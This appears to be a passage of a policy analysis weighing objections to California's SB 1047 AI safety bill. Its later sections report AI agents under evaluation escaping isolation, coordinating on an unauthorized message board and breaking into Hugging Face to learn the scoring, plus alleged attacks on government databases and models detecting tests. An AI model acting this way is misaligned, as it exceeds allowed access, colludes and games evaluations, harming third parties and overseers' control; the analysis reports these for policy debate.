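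Saying that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues "debunked" the worry about dangerous abilities overstates what they showed. They found that the models they examined improve predictably, but predictable improvements can still be large. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes Schaeffer as saying, "With bigger models, you get better performance." According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists think the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. The phrase about "sparks" comes from a Microsoft paper on GPT-4, a model Schaeffer and colleagues did not test.

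If abilities do grow smoothly, developers are more likely to notice a dangerous one in advance, which makes the testing that SB 1047 required more useful. All-or-nothing scores are also sometimes appropriate, because some attacks fail unless every step works. For such an attack, a fairly small improvement could take a model from useless to useful.

### "Entirely theoretical"

The August 27 letter, which R Street Institute posted, gives two reasons for calling the bill's harms theoretical. First, there are "no real-world examples" of third parties misusing foundation models to cause mass casualties. Second, it quotes a statement, which the groups attribute to "the latest independent academic research", that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills and therefore "pose no existential threat to humanity".

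That quotation is from a ScienceDaily summary. It closely follows the first sentence of the University of Bath's press release *AI poses no existential threat to humanity, new study finds* (2024), which also calls the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 1,000 experiments on models with up to 175 billion parameters. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues took away the examples and similar help, abilities that earlier researchers had described as emergent did not appear. They concluded that a combination of in-context learning, memory and skill with language explains what the models can do.

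Two researchers led the work, and they describe its implications differently. Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt says in TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". In her view, they show that the evidence doesn't support the emergence of complex thinking skills, and that people can control the models' learning well. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath goes further. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), he writes that the models pose no existential threat and that policymakers should concentrate on present dangers such as fake news. One of the study's leaders therefore holds the same conclusion as the eight groups, so they did not invent it.

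The study still does little to support their argument. The bill's critical harms include events far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The study examines whether models develop skills on their own, but a person who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that knows a lot and follows instructions, and Tayyar Madabushi attributes both abilities to current models. Lu and colleagues also didn't test anything close to a covered model. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, roughly a three-hundredth of the bill's threshold.

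### "Science fiction"

In TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI and an adjunct professor at Stanford, urged Newsom not to give in to "irresponsible fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". After the veto, he wrote in *A victory for innovation and open source* that regulation should rest on "science, not science-fiction".

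A more specific remark by Ng appears in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of criticism by one of the groups that signed the August 27 letter. He says that a "dystopian science-fiction scenario" had "little basis in reality", referring to a 2023 statement on human extinction from the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund sponsored SB 1047.

Context Fund also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "Policy makers should not listen to fringe AI doomers." VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that LeCun publicly rebuked the bill's supporters one day after Hinton endorsed it. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* has the strongest wording. It leads with a quotation that calls existential risks an "illusion" spread by "a handful of delusional think tanks".

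None of these remarks comes with evidence, and most are about extinction. Ng can reject the idea that AI will wipe out humanity and still think that someone might use a model in an attack, as he does. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) wrote that nobody has found a way to prevent people from adapting an AI model to harmful uses. The TIME op-ed therefore gets the code "evidence lacking". That code is marked as doubtful because Ng doesn't contrast "hypothetical" with anything that would settle its meaning. LeCun's remark gets "denies", also marked as doubtful because the remark is so short.

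### Present harms first

Li and Lofgren object that SB 1047 passed over harms people already suffer. Li mentions bias and deepfakes, and Lofgren adds misinformation, environmental damage and job losses. Lofgren and Eshoo make a similar complaint, contrasting the bill's "speculative misuse" with scams and fake pornography.

The paper that Lofgren cites supports her ranking of the evidence. In it, Kapoor and colleagues examined two kinds of misuse in detail. They judged that open models added little risk when attackers used them to search for software flaws, as long as defenders kept better access to such tools. They found that open models considerably increased the risk from fake sexual images of real people, and that there was no good defense against these.

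But better evidence for one harm is a reason to pass a law about that harm. It is a reason to reject a different law only if the two laws compete for money, enforcement or legislators' time, which Li and Lofgren don't show. Other opponents supply some evidence that they don't compete. The eight groups told Newsom that the Legislature had advanced several bills against people who misuse AI, and Ng praised a bill on deepfake pornography that the US Senate had passed unanimously in July. These examples don't answer Lofgren's points about jobs and the environment.

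Supporters replied to Li by defending the bill's choice of harms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist often skeptical of claims about AI's abilities, lists the critical harms in an open letter to her, *Dear Fei-Fei*, and says he can't see what would justify exempting developers from guarding against them.

Li's op-ed in Fortune also drew a reply there from Bengio (2024), *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, which Wiener's office helped to arrange. People were already using an open model on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model. Bengio argued that the same would be true of a more dangerous model, so a developer has to take precautions before releasing it.

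### If the danger is real, would the bill reduce it?

Several opponents argued that the bill would do little good even if AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Their arguments need to be considered separately, partly because some of them conflict.

**Criminal law.** Ramaswamy cites federal statutes against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer attacks. He concludes that a law aimed at AI rather than bad conduct "brings little marginal benefit". The eight groups likewise say the bill should hold bad actors responsible instead of regulating model development.

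This argument works if the threat of prison already deters almost everyone who would use a model to kill people, or if developers can do nothing to hinder those it doesn't deter. Ramaswamy defends neither claim. Someone who plans a massacre is often willing to be punished or to die, and prosecution comes too late to save the victims. Federal law bans biological weapons and also restricts who may possess dangerous pathogens, and few people think the ban makes the restrictions unnecessary.

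Criminal statutes of this kind also need a person to prosecute. When a model acts with limited human oversight, there might be no guilty person, so the bill's test is whether the model's conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

**Physical materials.** Lofgren and Eshoo would prefer federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is their best argument about effectiveness, because a safer chatbot would do little to stop an attacker who can easily find the instructions but not the equipment. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that interventions at later stages might work better.

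The argument doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which need no special materials, or to harm by a model acting without a human attacker. It is also hard to reconcile with Ramaswamy's, because if criminal penalties were enough, the country would not need tighter control of physical tools. Lofgren and Eshoo would also have to show why a government should choose between controlling laboratory equipment and requiring developers to test their models, since it could do both.

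Lofgren and Eshoo point out that if California restricts the release of a powerful model's derivatives, Californians can still download derivatives released in another state. They expect the bill to have "minimal effect" on people who want to build weapons.

Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz also argues that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by moving out of state, because it would not regulate conduct outside California. Bengio and three other professors, who wrote to state leaders in support of the bill, read it as applying to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. On that reading, a large American company that moved to Texas could escape the bill only by giving up its Californian customers.

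A foreign developer with no business in California could have avoided the bill. This gap was more serious by 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, one of the most capable models of its time. So Lofgren and Eshoo were right that a determined attacker might get a model from outside the bill's reach. How much this would have weakened the bill depends on whether the best models come from companies it covered.

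Andrew Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argues that regulators can judge whether a blender is safe, but can learn nothing about safety by examining the motor. He wants laws to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than models.

The comparison with motors suits many AI products. It is weaker for the bill's critical harms, because a motor plays the same modest role in every machine, while a model might supply the scarce expertise an attack requires. The bill tried to cover only such cases by excluding harms caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere and by requiring that a model "materially" enable the harm.

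Ng's account of AI's weaknesses also strengthens the case against releasing a dangerous model. He notes that there is no known way to stop people from fine-tuning the safeguards out of an open model, and that users can get around those of closed models. He concludes that the law requires the impossible, but someone who takes the danger seriously might instead conclude that developers should find out what a model can do before they release it.

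### From "no precedent" to "no need to act"

The eight groups correctly said they knew of no mass-casualty attack in which someone had misused a foundation model. This supports a veto only if a state should wait for a harm to happen before requiring precautions, or at least if the lack of a precedent shows that the risk is too small to matter.

The record was too short to show that. OpenAI released ChatGPT about 21 months before the groups wrote. If AI-enabled attacks with mass casualties happened at random, once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in 21 months would still be about 17 percent. If they happened once a decade on average, the chance would be about 84 percent, so 21 months without an attack would be likely even at a level of risk that most people would find intolerable.

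The record also came from models too small for the bill to cover. Ramaswamy counted at least three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but no developer was then known to have passed the bill's threshold of 10^26.

A legislature can't act on every harm that has never happened, so it needs a reason to single this one out. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites no studies and mostly offers the judgment of its signatories, who include Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They grant that the nature and timing of the risks are uncertain, but call them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. They also think some could emerge within years, not decades.

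Supporters of the bill answer the "science fiction" charge by saying that if the risks are fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company could still object, because it would have to write a protocol, test its models and pay an auditor whether or not the danger was real, and it might fear a lawsuit over a harm it had not caused. The supporters' better argument is that failing to prepare for real risks could lead to enormous damage, while preparing for fictional ones would only mean some unnecessary testing. How persuasive this is depends on how expensive the bill would have been.

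Bengio and colleagues also said that dropping the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year", when companies released the next generation of models.

### Li's 2025 report

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and Jennifer Chayes (a dean at UC Berkeley) to advise the state on AI. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), dated June 17, 2025. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also a joint first author of the paper Lofgren cited.

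Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill, but they reject the idea that policymakers must wait for observed harm. They count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The example shows that a precedent isn't always necessary, but not that forecasts about AI are reliable enough. Physicists understand nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands language models, and Bommasani and colleagues call the methods for testing AI "nascent and ad hoc".

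Bommasani and colleagues make a stronger argument with their historical cases. Researchers were writing about weak computer security in the 1970s, while the internet was still a small government project. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. The government prosecuted him, but the design flaws remained, and they were much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that waiting also does harm. They are "uncertain" whether the most pessimistic analysts are right about AI, but say that inaction is extremely harmful if those analysts are right.

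Bommasani and colleagues agree with Lofgren about which harms have the best evidence. Drawing on an international report that Bengio led, they describe the evidence on scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations as established, and the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. Lofgren took a similar ranking as a reason to set SB 1047 aside for further study. Bommasani and colleagues use it to argue for rules that produce better evidence, such as public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. SB 1047 included some of these measures, but Bommasani and colleagues do not call for its liability provisions.

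Li's op-ed never denied that AI could cause a catastrophe, so she did not retract anything by putting her name to this. But signing it weakens her complaint about priorities. The 2025 report leaves out AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centers and many kinds of misuse, because Newsom had asked mainly about frontier models. A law about frontier models could have a limited scope for a similar reason.

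### What developers found in 2025

Bommasani and colleagues also describe what developers reported in the months after the veto:

- In February 2025, OpenAI rated its latest system "Medium" for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from models acting on their own.
- In April, it said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test.
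- In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time called for these safeguards when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

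These findings are strong evidence against calling the risks "entirely theoretical". The companies were describing their own products, and at least one of them added protections as a result. The findings also mean that Lofgren's claim about scientific evidence needs updating. OpenAI warned about help that novices would not otherwise have, which is close to the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had found too little research on. The prediction by Bengio and colleagues was partly correct, because within a year the next generation of models had given developers much more reason for concern.

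The evidence still came from tests of what models could do, mostly run by the companies themselves. Answering a virologist's questions is easier than growing a virus. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so tests may understate the danger. This supports Lofgren's other premise, that the science of testing was too immature for the bill to rely on.

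Two of the arguments about effectiveness also look different. Bommasani and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 could help users find sources of nuclear-grade uranium. If models can help people get materials as well as information, controls on physical tools and safeguards on models protect against some of the same attacks. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards without SB 1047. An opponent could say that the bill was therefore unnecessary, at least for companies like Anthropic, and a supporter could answer that Anthropic's policy doesn't bind less careful competitors.

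### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, one of the organizations that had asked Wiener to change the bill two years earlier. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

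The press release from Bath had called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". The break-in shows that Newsom could have learned little about future models from the experiments by Lu and colleagues. It doesn't refute those experiments, because the agents of 2026 were far more capable than the models tested.

The break-in also fits poorly with the argument that the law should punish people who misuse AI. According to METR, the agents were not carrying out an outsider's plan to attack Hugging Face. The damage happened while the developer was testing its own model, so no one had built the kind of harmful application that Ng thought regulators should look for.

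California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state sued without SB 1047, which supports opponents' argument that the bill duplicated existing remedies. But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions beforehand.

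It is uncertain whether the bill would have prevented the break-in. The break-in happened during an evaluation, and the bill's ban on using a model that carried an unreasonable risk did not apply to training or evaluation. But the duties that began before training, including having a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down, would have applied if the agents ran on a covered model.

The break-in does not appear to have been a critical harm. The agents acted with limited human oversight, and a person who did the same might well have committed a crime, so their conduct resembles the third kind of harm in the bill. But that kind also required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the accounts of the break-in describe nothing on that scale. The developers' findings from 2025 were test results, so they don't qualify either. The eight groups said there was no example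 of a third party using a model to cause mass casualties, and neither the break-in nor the findings provides one.

The break-in might instead have counted as a "safety incident", which OpenAI would have had to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

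## Objections to liability, perjury and vague duties

Y Combinator told Wiener in June 2024 that the person who misuses a language model should be responsible, not its developer. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the passage, and most opponents who wrote about liability made a similar point. People can hold this view whether or not they think AI is dangerous, because it concerns who should take precautions and who should pay.

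### The tool and its user

With every step written out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI model is a general tool that people can put to countless uses.
2. Its developer cannot foresee or control every use.
3. The law should not hold people responsible for harm that they could not foresee or control.
4. SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for whatever other people did with their models.
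5. So legislators should drop the bill and punish the people who misuse models.

Y Combinator relies on the principle in step 3 without stating it. Other opponents make the same case. Li, whose op-ed CalChamber (2024) summarized for its members, argued that the bill's penalties "unduly punish" developers because no developer can predict every possible use. Travis Porco, who signed the September *Open Letter*, said that nobody blames car manufacturers when criminals misuse cars.

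Steps 1 and 2 are true, but they prove less than they seem to. A hotel owner can't foresee every crime a guest might suffer, but she can foresee that a thief will try an unlocked door. SB 1047 named a few kinds of catastrophe, and a developer can ask in advance whether a model would help someone cause one. Step 3 doesn't excuse a developer who doesn't ask. Negligence law already applies the same principle, sometimes making people liable for failing to guard against a crime they should have foreseen.

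Opponents who conclude that only the user should be liable need the stronger premise that a maker never shares responsibility with a deliberate wrongdoer. Some laws come close to this. Since 2005 Congress has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Cars help the opponents less, because federal safety standards require carmakers to build in protection against theft, which guards against misuse by strangers.

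Making the user pay also has a practical problem, because the user may not have enough money to cover the damage. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a shooter who causes far more damage than he could ever pay for. It proposes that the seller should cover the rest, and that a product is too dangerous to sell if the seller can't. The bill's threshold for a damaging cyberattack was $500 million. An attacker worth $1 million could pay only 0.2% of that, and sending him to prison wouldn't compensate the victims. This is a reason for someone else to share the liability, although it doesn't settle whether that should be the developer, an insurer or the state.

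The remaining step, step 4, is a claim about the bill. It is false if developers only had to take sensible precautions against a short list of disasters, though the tool argument would be a very good one if they had to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models.

### Whether developers had to guarantee safety

The bill's early text gave opponents some grounds for complaint. In April, Chamber of Progress objected in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", and called the bill's positive safety determination effectively impossible. To make that determination, a developer had to reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities and leave a margin for safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

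It is hard to see how anyone could have made this determination for a new kind of model before training it, so the trade group was right on that point. But a developer who couldn't make it could still train the model after adopting the safeguards. And a hazardous capability meant the ability to enable a catastrophe, which is far narrower than "every conceivable harm".

The claim was weaker by June. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and nine other signers wrote that the limited duty exemption "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The letter mentions both the $100 million condition, which legislators added on June 5, and the exemption, which they removed on June 20, so the claim should be checked against the June 5 text.

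The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that text with the proposed changes marked. A developer "may determine" whether a model qualifies for the exemption, so claiming the exemption was optional. To claim it, the developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, which the bill defined as less than certainty, so the developer did not have to guarantee this. A developer who claimed the exemption by mistake but in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the ordinary duties.

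The signers had a point about timing, because developers had to decide on the exemption before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer would have to train the model to learn whether the training was allowed. This was an overstatement, because a developer without the exemption could still train under the safeguards. But the committee's staff agreed that the arrangement was confusing, and the committee removed it.

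Researchers at Caltech used the phrase "virtually impossible" in their letter, and Brookings agrees that nobody could prove every possible use of a model safe. But when the letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance, with the same disclaimer about certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped push the standard out of the bill.

The misreading was an easy one to make. "Assurance" sounds a lot like "guarantee", and the committee's own staff, who favored the bill, wrote that an original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of lightly fine-tuned copies. (How far a developer could answer for copies of a model whose weights it had released is a separate dispute.)

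Suppose a developer uses the best known methods to test whether its model helps people make nerve agents, finds a weakness and fixes it. A year later a chemist discovers a way around the fix that no researcher had imagined, and hundreds of people die. If the developer had guaranteed safety, it would be liable. Under reasonable care, the deaths alone wouldn't prove a violation, and a court would ask whether the testing and the fix were good enough given what people knew then. Reasonable assurance probably set a stricter test of the developer's precautions, but it too allowed for failure.

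In SafeSecureAI's *Setting the Record Straight*, Encode Justice replied to the bill's critics in Congress that developers had to take reasonable care because nobody can foresee all harms. Even after the August amendments, eight groups objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), sent on August 27, that developers would have to provide "“reasonable care” that their models won’t create harm". This wording is odd because a developer can take reasonable care and harm can still follow.

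### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" and that no other product faces perjury as a standard of product liability. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) reproduces the paragraph containing both claims.

Perjury punishes a person for lying, not for how a product performs. The June 20 amendments required a senior officer to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms the model might reasonably cause, what the company's assessment had found, how likely the safety protocol was to fall short, and how the officer had checked all this. California's standard, as Brookings quotes it, requires that the person "willfully" stated that the information was true while knowing it was false. An officer who overlooked a misuse that nobody at the company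 had thought of would not have been lying.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury, and that people also sign tax returns and driver's license applications under penalty of perjury. He was right about the law, and the claim was false under every version of the bill that contained the perjury clause.

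Other investors had described the clause more carefully. According to a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, a developer could be jailed for "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities to the new agency. In August, the venture capital association NVCA also warned of possible imprisonment for misrepresentation in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). If "misrepresenting" means lying, both statements were fair until August 19, when the Legislature dropped the perjury clause.

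The best version of the perjury objection is in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Ramaswamy's August 2 letter for Andreessen Horowitz. He concedes that Wiener's account of perjury is "generally correct", but argues that the certificate required judgments rather than facts, since no one can measure the "magnitude" of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. An officer might then be prosecuted for leaving out a dire consequence, even a very unlikely one.

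That last step doesn't follow, because leaving out a remote possibility isn't a knowing lie, and the text covered only harms that a model might "reasonably" cause. But a prosecutor could have found an employee's worried email and argued that the officer knew. Brookings reports that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor for this reason. Although it adds that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer, fear of even an unlikely prosecution can change what people sign.

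Ramaswamy also predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every possible risk, which would make the certificates less informative. He cited research on company filings to financial regulators, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This is a good objection, and it would apply to any law that relies on signed statements about risk, even one without a threat of prison.

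His letter also describes an outdated provision of the bill. He writes that software developers had never had to certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". That timing applied to the exemption, which developers had to claim before training, but the June 20 amendments removed the exemption and made the remaining certificate due 30 days after release.

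Brookings says that ordinary civil liability for lying to the government replaced the perjury clause, and doubts that the change made much difference. The clause had helped the opposition a lot, though, because Y Combinator could tell founders that they might go to prison, a more memorable threat than a fine.

### Whether the liability was new

Wiener headed one part of his July 1 letter "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups". Ramaswamy replied with a section headed "SB 1047 creates new civil liability". The two headings don't quite contradict each other, because Ramaswamy left out "for startups". Ramaswamy was right that the bill would have created new liability. Whether startups could have faced it depends on whether they could have crossed the bill's thresholds.

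Wiener argued that anyone hurt by an AI model, large or small, could already sue its developer under existing tort law. Under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue, and only over the largest models. But a narrow liability can still be new, and in the same passage Wiener referred to "the liability created by SB 1047", which he called "profoundly smaller" than what already existed.

Existing law generally requires an injured person to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Under the July 3 text, the current version when Ramaswamy wrote, the state could seek penalties tied to the cost of computing power, as well as an order to shut down or delete a model. Tort law has nothing quite like these remedies. Wiener also wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". That description was too narrow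 even then, because an imminent threat to public safety was enough for several remedies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Ramaswamy's account of existing law is less convincing. He argues that developers have little to fear from tort suits because contracts govern most software use, and courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic losses between the parties to a contract. That rule has little bearing on the harms SB 1047 was about, such as deaths in a chemical attack, because the victims have usually signed no contract with an AI company and their families' claims aren't for purely economic loss.

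He didn't mention some provisions that would have helped his case. The final bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to its products. It would also have required courts to look past a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability unreasonably. It left all other laws in place, so developers would have been exposed to suits under the bill as well as under existing law. The ban on shifting liability to users is the part of the bill that conflicts most clearly with his view that responsibility belongs with them.

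### What remained to object to

Lofgren complained that companies would have to follow guidance that nobody had written. Her complaint was one version out of date. The June 5 text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance", but the June 20 amendments required them only to "consider" it, and the final text kept that word.

But developers still had to test for dangers that scientists had only begun to learn how to measure. Ramaswamy pointed to the lack of standard benchmarks, which would be a problem for auditors as much as for companies. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng quoted the duty to protect a model in ways "appropriate in light of the risks" and noted that leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate. The final text added "reasonable" to that sentence without further explanation.

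Supporters could answer that reasonable care adjusts to the state of the science, so a developer wouldn't be negligent for failing to run a test that didn't exist. But this doesn't help an engineer decide which of several imperfect tests to run, or how bad a result should stop a release.

ITPro reported that Y Combinator thought the bill's terms were so loose that they would be "fodder for judges". Another signer of the *Open Letter*, the entrepreneur Danielle Fong, called the bill's standard of reasonable care "insufficiently clear". Brookings counters that the phrase has hundreds of years of precedent. But none of those precedents concerns a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and the bill's four factors for judging a developer's care were "relevant but not conclusive".

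Developers faced the same uncertainty without the bill, because courts would apply reasonable care in an ordinary lawsuit. By listing four factors for a court to consider, the bill probably made the standard a little clearer, while making it more expensive to guess wrong.

NVCA called the bill's fines of 10 and 30 percent "excessively harsh". It quoted June wording that based the fines on all development costs except labor, but Ramaswamy's letter of August 2 already described them as a share of computing costs alone.

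The penalty clause covered any violation that caused bodily harm or property damage, with no minimum, so in principle a company could have faced the maximum fine over a minor injury. For a first violation involving a $100 million model, the maximum was 10 percent, or $10 million. That is only 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that would count as a critical harm, but the clause didn't require a critical harm. A judge could have set a much lower fine, and probably would have, but opponents were entitled to object to the maximum.

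Legislators later moved a long way toward the critics' position on penalties. In 2025, while considering SB 53, a narrower successor that Newsom signed that September, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed SB 53, so heavy penalties can't have been their only reason for opposing SB 1047.

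**Action before any harm.** Brookings is wrong to say that after the August amendments the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The enrolled text attaches that kind of condition to civil penalties but not to injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, gives the example in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) of a court telling a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability before it goes on selling a model. The text also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The Legislature had deleted the references to shutting down and erasing models, but a judge might have read that phrase to allow such orders.

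An injunction before harm is the only remedy that could save the victims of a mass-casualty attack, but it also requires a judge to settle a technical dispute when nobody has been hurt and the experts disagree.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic made the most developed argument against acting early. Its "Support If Amended" letter accepted that the risks were real, but it counts as an opposition document because the company asked for changes. Anthropic wanted to move from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". In a sentence that a reader quotes in *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, the company proposed holding developers responsible "for causing actual catastrophes" instead of deciding which precautions they should take. The same sentence calls catastrophes "still hypothetical", meaning only that none had happened yet.

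The case for deterrence is that companies know more than legislators about how to make models safe, and that best practices were changing every few months, so a rule written in 2024 might have locked in a useless test. A company that knows it will pay for a disaster has a reason to find the precautions that work.

A company can lose only what it has, which limits how well liability can deter it. A developer worth $2 billion faces the same financial ruin from a $2 billion disaster as from a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. Liability fails to deter a penniless attacker for the same reason. Deterrence also works poorly on executives who sincerely believe their model is safe, and they may be the ones who most need an outside check.

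The Legislature's August 19 amendments gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, whose detailed guidance the company had considered too inflexible for a young field, and limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. Brookings judged that the limit on penalties significantly weakened the bill's power to protect people.

Afterwards, Anthropic (2024) still listed the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions as "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than before. It also objected to the duty on cloud companies to identify customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it found too broad. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company worried that the state's Government Operations Agency could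 bring detailed regulation back indirectly by setting binding rules for private auditors. But Anthropic now cautiously supported the bill. It thought that linking liability to a written protocol would push companies to deal with foreseeable risks early. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

### Whether a reasonableness standard would freeze safety practice

Chilson had objected in June that the bill demanded a guarantee. In September, once the standard was reasonable care, he told Newsom that it would "freeze AI safety practices at their current state". He argued that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and that the safest choice would be to "do exactly what everyone else is doing". Anyone who tried a new approach would risk a huge liability, and the resulting monoculture would make AI less safe.

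The bill would have created the pressure he describes. One of the four factors was whether a developer's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers, and because developers would have had to publish their protocols, they could easily have copied one another. A safety team with an unusual idea would have had to persuade its lawyers that a jury would understand it.

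But copying other developers' practices would not have guaranteed protection from liability. The bill treated industry practice as "relevant but not conclusive," so a court could find a whole industry careless, as one did in 1932. That year a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tug owners didn't supply them. The bill's factors also included the rigor of a developer's own investigation, which copying wouldn't satisfy.

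Chilson's argument applies to some innovations more than others. A company that keeps the usual tests and adds a new one takes little legal risk, and might get credit for a better protocol. A company that replaces the usual tests with something unproven takes a real risk, even if the replacement is better. The bill might have made companies slower to drop bad methods, which matters in a field where many of the methods are bad, but it would have done less to discourage them from adding new ones.

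He also needs to explain why the freeze hadn't already happened, since developers faced ordinary negligence suits under the same standard of care with or without SB 1047. The bill would have raised the stakes and made comparisons easier, so at most it would have strengthened an existing effect. Because it never became law, nobody can measure by how much.

### What the state could do without the bill

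Porco told Newsom that existing laws already covered malicious use and that special rules were unnecessary. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is the first good test of what existing law covers, although nobody in that case used a model maliciously.

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two general laws in its caption, neither written with AI in mind. One bans unfair competition, which in California includes almost any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other allows suits over public nuisances, meaning conditions that endanger or obstruct a community.

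Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public that it would tightly control its experiments while it knowingly tested dangerous models, with safeguards removed, in a flawed environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases containing health information. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

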